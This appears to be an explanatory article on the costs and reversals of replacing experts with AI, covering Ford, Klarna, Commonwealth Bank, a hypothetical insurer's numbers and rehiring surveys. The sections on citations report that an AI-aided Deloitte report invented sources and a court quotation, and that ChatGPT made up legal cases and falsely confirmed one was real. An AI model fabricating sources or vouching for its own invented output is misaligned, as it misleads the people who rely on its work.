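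Buyers now have more need to check sellers' claims, because generative AI can attempt almost any task and a vendor can demonstrate it on the ones it does well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (May 2026) questioned one such demonstration in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and argued for independent evaluation. Generative AI products can also change more often than the first sepsis model hospitals used. That model's coefficients stayed the same until Epic released a new version, whereas a vendor of a chatbot or agent may replace the underlying model several times a year, leaving the buyer with test results for an older version. A buyer needs to keep its test cases, leave them out of anything it sends the vendor for training, and run them again after every change.

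## What happens when organisations replace experts with AI?

A company that dismisses experts after buying an AI tool sees the wage saving in its next set of accounts. The problems take longer to appear and often fall on another department. They include extra checking, questions that only a dismissed employee could have answered, and mistakes that customers report months later. Ford, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank have admitted that they expected too much of AI or cut jobs too soon. All three still rely on it, and Klarna and Commonwealth Bank expect to need fewer people.

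### A 30% cut that stops paying

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe three ways automation changes the demand for workers. Machines take over tasks from people, which reduces demand. Production also becomes cheaper, so firms can sell more and hire people for the remaining tasks. Finally, new tasks may appear that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weak productivity growth.

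Workers do worst when automation takes their tasks but barely reduces costs. The two economists call this "so-so technologies", and Robohub quotes Acemoglu's examples of self-service checkouts and automated phone menus. These save the firm a little money and leave the customer to do some of the work. The firm has no reason to hire more people or raise pay.

A hypothetical insurer employs 100 claims assessors, who each cost $80,000 a year, or $50 an hour, and decide 2,000 claims a year. The insurer pays $500,000 a year for AI that drafts the decisions, and dismisses 30 assessors. If the other 70 can handle all 200,000 claims in their normal hours and make no more mistakes than before, the insurer saves $2.4 million a year in wages, or $1.9 million after paying for the AI. If they need longer, each extra minute per claim costs about $167,000 a year in overtime. If correcting a wrong decision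 costs $400, each additional wrong decision per 100 claims costs $800,000 a year.

| What happens | Extra checking per claim | Extra wrong decisions per 100 claims | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes fewer mistakes than the staff did | None | 1 fewer | +$2.7 million |
| The plan works | None | None | +$1.9 million |
| Some checking, a few more mistakes | 3 minutes | 0.5 | +$1.0 million |
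| More of both | 6 minutes | 1 | +$0.1 million |
| Slightly more mistakes still | 6 minutes | 1.5 | −$0.3 million |

The fourth row shows so-so automation. The cost of deciding a claim has fallen from $40 to $39.50, and 30 people have lost their jobs. If the plan had worked, the cost would have fallen to $30.50, and the insurer could have lowered its prices, won customers and perhaps needed to rehire some of the 30.

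A plan that left out time for checking AI output could easily be six minutes short per claim. After the cut, the insurer has about 34 minutes of staff time per claim. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that Canadian workers who use generative AI on a task spend 33% of their time on it checking and refining the result, which here would be about 11 minutes.

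In the last row, the claims manager can still report a gain of $900,000 while the company loses $300,000, if the department's budget covers wages, overtime and software but another department pays for complaints. The first row matters just as much. When the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, as a current model probably would in checking simple facts, keeping those people costs money and reduces accuracy.

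### Ford's veteran engineers

People cite Ford more often than any other case against replacing experts with AI, and they often misreport it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that the carmaker hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. They train junior staff, reprogram AI tools that were not working well, and run compulsory weekly reviews in which engineers look for weak points in a design before it reaches the factory.

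In Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford describes the 350 engineers in the story as a mixture of internal promotions and new talent. It did not say, as many readers concluded, that it had fired them, replaced them with AI and begged them to return. But Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that the company had wrongly expected a high-quality product from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements", and had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Written requirements may omit what an engineer learned from seeing a hose connection fail in three earlier models.

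The results since then are encouraging but hard to interpret. Ford rose from 10th to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. But it had also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under one executive in 2023, and installed more than 1,000 AI cameras at 33 plants to alert operators when a connection looks wrong, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the veteran engineers. The survey also covers only the first months of ownership, whereas the faults behind Ford's recalls, which were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, may take years to emerge. Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, when it was already hiring veterans. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, calls recall costs a lagging measure, which is fair, since most of the recalled cars were designed before the new reviews began.

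Ford has not turned against AI either. Rosenholtz suspects that the veteran engineers are training their own replacements, and notes that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers. If the engineers do put what they know into the software, Ford may need fewer of them later, though it would still have needed them to reach that point.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

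Customer service has produced the best-known reversals, and also the strongest evidence that replacement can last.

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched a chatbot in early 2024 that it claimed could do the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began hiring people again, but DevX reports that the new scheme, in which remote workers answer customers on demand, started with only two agents. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would otherwise keep leaving vacancies unfilled.

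By November 2025, Klarna estimated that its chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). The company employs about 3,000 people, roughly half as many as in 2022. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. About a fifth of the staff leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 within two years, so his forecast implies that it will still hire roughly one person for every two who leave.

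Klarna's quarterly revenue meanwhile more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $433 million to $903 million, according to Computer Weekly. It lost $26 million in the last quarter of 2025, but CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs* (2026) attributes this mainly to processing and funding costs, which have little to do with customer service. Klarna (2026) then reported adjusted operating income of $91 million for the second quarter of 2026, about three times that of a year earlier.

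These results show that the cuts have not stopped Klarna from growing. They don't measure what AI contributed, because a payments company can lend more money without hiring many more people. They are also consistent with Siemiatkowski's admission about quality, since a company can give its customers worse service and still make more money.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer-service jobs. The bank said the bot was reducing calls, but according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank told Information Age that its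 assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant after all. It apologised and let the 45 workers choose whether to stay.

The union had an interest in telling the story this way, but the bank conceded the main point. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The bank could have made that mistake in forecasting demand with any labour-saving tool, and it does not show how well the bot answered the calls it took.

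But a year later, in May 2026, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a person, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. In July, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of chat jobs at Nutun, a contractor in Johannesburg, had gone. "Resolved" may include customers who gave up, so the bank should also check how many contact it again within a week. Even so, a chatbot that needed a person for half of its conversations could not have replaced so many people. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft had reduced its customer-service workforce from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years. In May, the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that smaller teams would do some of its work and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers", according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*.

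The remaining staff handle the one conversation in ten that the chatbot could not finish. These conversations are probably harder, so the remaining jobs may require more expertise than the ones that disappeared, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts when machines take the simple tasks.

Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, also automated customer service, with a chatbot that handled about 47% of enquiries, but it kept more of its staff. International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that Ingka retrained many of its support staff as interior design advisers instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs. The design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024, though it is unclear how much of that came from the retrained staff. This option depends on having something else for the staff to sell, so a bank that already has enough mortgage advisers can't absorb hundreds of chat agents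 this way.

### Citations that did not exist

Organisations can also replace part of an expert's work with AI without dismissing anyone, and then skip the check meant to make this safe. In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits. Paoli (2025) reports that the review, which cost about US$290,000, cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The department that commissioned it, DEWR, had already published it. Emails released by DEWR include a media enquiry prompted by a welfare academic who had noticed many errors.

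Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of the contract, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm therefore had a process for catching such errors, but its staff did not follow it.

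Checking the references would have been cheap. If the document had 150 references and each took five minutes to look up, the work would have taken twelve and a half hours and, at $200 an hour, cost $2,500, less than 1% of the fee. Checking is cheap in legal work too. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes.

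An invented reference is one of the easiest AI errors to find, because a person or a program can look it up. A real source that doesn't support the argument is much harder to spot. A client who finds one invented reference should worry about the rest of the document, because a reviewer who didn't check whether the papers existed is unlikely to have checked their findings.

### What surveys of rehiring measure

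Reversals of AI-driven job cuts get more news coverage than cuts that worked, because a company whose cuts worked has little to announce. Surveys should be a better guide than news coverage to how common reversals are, but the most quoted ones come from companies with something to sell. Robert Half, which published its results in *Navigating the AI era*, is a staffing firm. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software. Careerminds, whose survey appears in *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (Tilo, 2026), is paid by employers to help the people they lay off.

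| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, 2026 | More than 2,000 American hiring managers | 32% had restored positions cut after adopting AI |
| Orgvue, 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders of large organisations | 39% had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of these thought it was the wrong decision |
| Careerminds, 2026 | 600 human-resources staff whose employers had made layoffs | 68% of those with AI-led layoffs had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles |

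The 32% is probably the share of managers who restored positions among those who had cut them, though reports differ. WPXI, an American television station, reports it that way. People Matters reports it as a share of all managers, and Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* also says that "3 in 10 employers" cut positions and later restored them. If 40% of 2,000 managers had cut positions, about the share in Orgvue's survey, WPXI's reading would mean that 256 of those 800 managers restored them. The other reading would mean that 640 did, or four in five, which is hard to believe. WPXI's reading also fits Robert Half's Canadian survey, which clearly counts only managers who had cut positions and finds 34%, and Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026), which gives 32% for employers that had cut jobs to save money through AI.

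Even if a third of employers reverse their cuts, far fewer than a third of the jobs may return. If ten companies each cut 30 jobs and three of them refill five, 30% of the companies have reversed but only 5% of the jobs have returned. Digital Watch's *Companies call back workers as AI fails to replace jobs* reports that about 5.3% of laid-off workers had returned, based on records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies analysed by Visier, which sells software for this kind of analysis. Such records are better evidence than opinions, but these cover layoffs of every kind and don't count jobs refilled by new people.

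Employers may refill a job for reasons other than AI's failure to do it. In Robert Half's Canadian survey, which let managers give several reasons, 38% of those who restored positions cited a need for more oversight than they had expected, and 38% cited business growth. In the American survey, 40% said that AI lacked knowledge of the organisation.

Some of the original cuts may have had little to do with AI. In Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), an analyst at Visier says AI can be a "very convenient explanation" for layoffs. NJBIA, a business association in New Jersey, describes a survey in which 59% of 1,000 hiring managers said they stress AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money troubles. If such a company hires again when its finances recover, a survey will count that as a failure of AI. But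 managers may also be reluctant to admit an expensive mistake, which would make the surveys understate the problem.

The research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders and found that only 20% had reduced their staff while adopting AI. This is more informative than predictions, which add little. TechSpot reports that Gartner and another research firm, Forrester, have each forecast that around half of certain AI-related cuts will be undone. Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, or 4.5% of the total, according to Fortune (2026). Larger cuts followed in 2026, including more than 4,000 people, or about 40% of the workforce, at the payments company Block. It is too early to know how those will turn out.

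None of these surveys compared the profits, error rates or customer complaints of companies that cut experts with those of similar companies that did not. The evidence so far shows only that many employers that cut jobs for AI have since restored some of them. The share ranges from about a third in Robert Half's survey and Orgvue's 2026 survey to more than two thirds in the Careerminds survey.

### What an organisation can measure before it cuts

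Part of an expert's work never appears in a job description, such as warning a colleague that a certain supplier's invoices are always wrong. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* reports that 32.9% of the human-resources staff in the Careerminds survey said they had lost critical skills through AI-led layoffs. Experts asked to write down everything they do will leave things out, especially if they suspect why the company wants to know. Taking them off the work while they are still employed reveals more. The insurer could move its 30 assessors to other projects for three months and count the claims that stall, the questions that still reach them and the overtime of the other 70. The trial should include a busy period, which Commonwealth Bank's assessment apparently did not allow for.

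The three-month trial would cost the insurer $600,000 in wages. If the insurer pays each dismissed assessor $40,000 in severance and then spends $40,000 recruiting and training a successor, making and then reversing the whole cut would cost $2.4 million, a full year's savings on wages. A trial that reliably exposes a bad cut is therefore worth paying for if the chance that the cut is bad exceeds one in four. A trial is worth less to a company that can shrink as Klarna has, by not replacing people who leave, because such a company pays no severance and can stop at any time. But it doesn't choose who goes, and may lose its best people first.

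Some staffing cuts take years to undo. IBM found that hiring fewer beginners led to a shortage of experienced staff several years later, according to International Business Times UK. Before cutting a role, an employer can check how long its last ten hires in that role took to work without supervision. If they took three years, it should make the cut in stages.

AI also repeats the same mistake in every similar case. Suppose a rule about water damage applies to one claim in 200. If one of an insurer's 100 assessors misreads it, that assessor gets 10 claims a year wrong. If an AI that has replaced all 100 misreads it, it gets all 1,000 wrong, and the insurer may face 1,000 customers with the same complaint, represented by the same lawyer. This can happen even if the AI makes fewer mistakes overall. The welfare system that Deloitte reviewed carried the same risk because it penalised jobseekers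 automatically, and City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* notes that the review found widespread problems with it.

An average error rate will not reveal such a mistake, so the insurer should test the AI on past claims of every type, including the rare ones, and check whether its errors cluster in particular types. After that, the insurer needs to audit the AI's decisions regularly. If somebody checks 50 random decisions a week, there is a 95% chance that they will see a water-damage claim within 12 weeks, by which time about 230 customers will have had the wrong answer. Uniform mistakes are easier to fix, because the insurer can correct the AI once and rerun every affected claim, whereas it would have a hard time finding the 10 claims that one assessor got wrong.

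An organisation depends more on its AI vendor as the people who could do the work leave. At first the insurer pays $500,000 a year for software that replaces $2.4 million of wages, so the vendor could more than quadruple its price before rehiring became cheaper. Competition limits price rises only if the insurer can switch vendors, which it can check by running its test claims through a rival product and estimating the cost of moving. The insurer should also prepare for the software being down. Seventy assessors working at their old speed could decide 70% of the claims, so each week without AI would leave about 1,150 undecided. The backlog will be larger if the assessors have forgotten how to work unaided, and the insurer could estimate how much larger by switching the AI off for a day as a drill.

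The last question is who pays for mistakes. Deloitte, which had a reputation to protect, apologised and refunded part of its fee to its client. The insurer would have less recourse if its software contract, like many, limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees. In the last row of the table above, the extra errors cost $1.2 million a year, and the vendor would owe at most $500,000 of that, if the insurer could prove the software was at fault. Before dismissing anyone, the insurer can estimate what its past errors cost from complaints and settlements, and ask its own liability insurer in writing whether the policy covers decisions that no person made.
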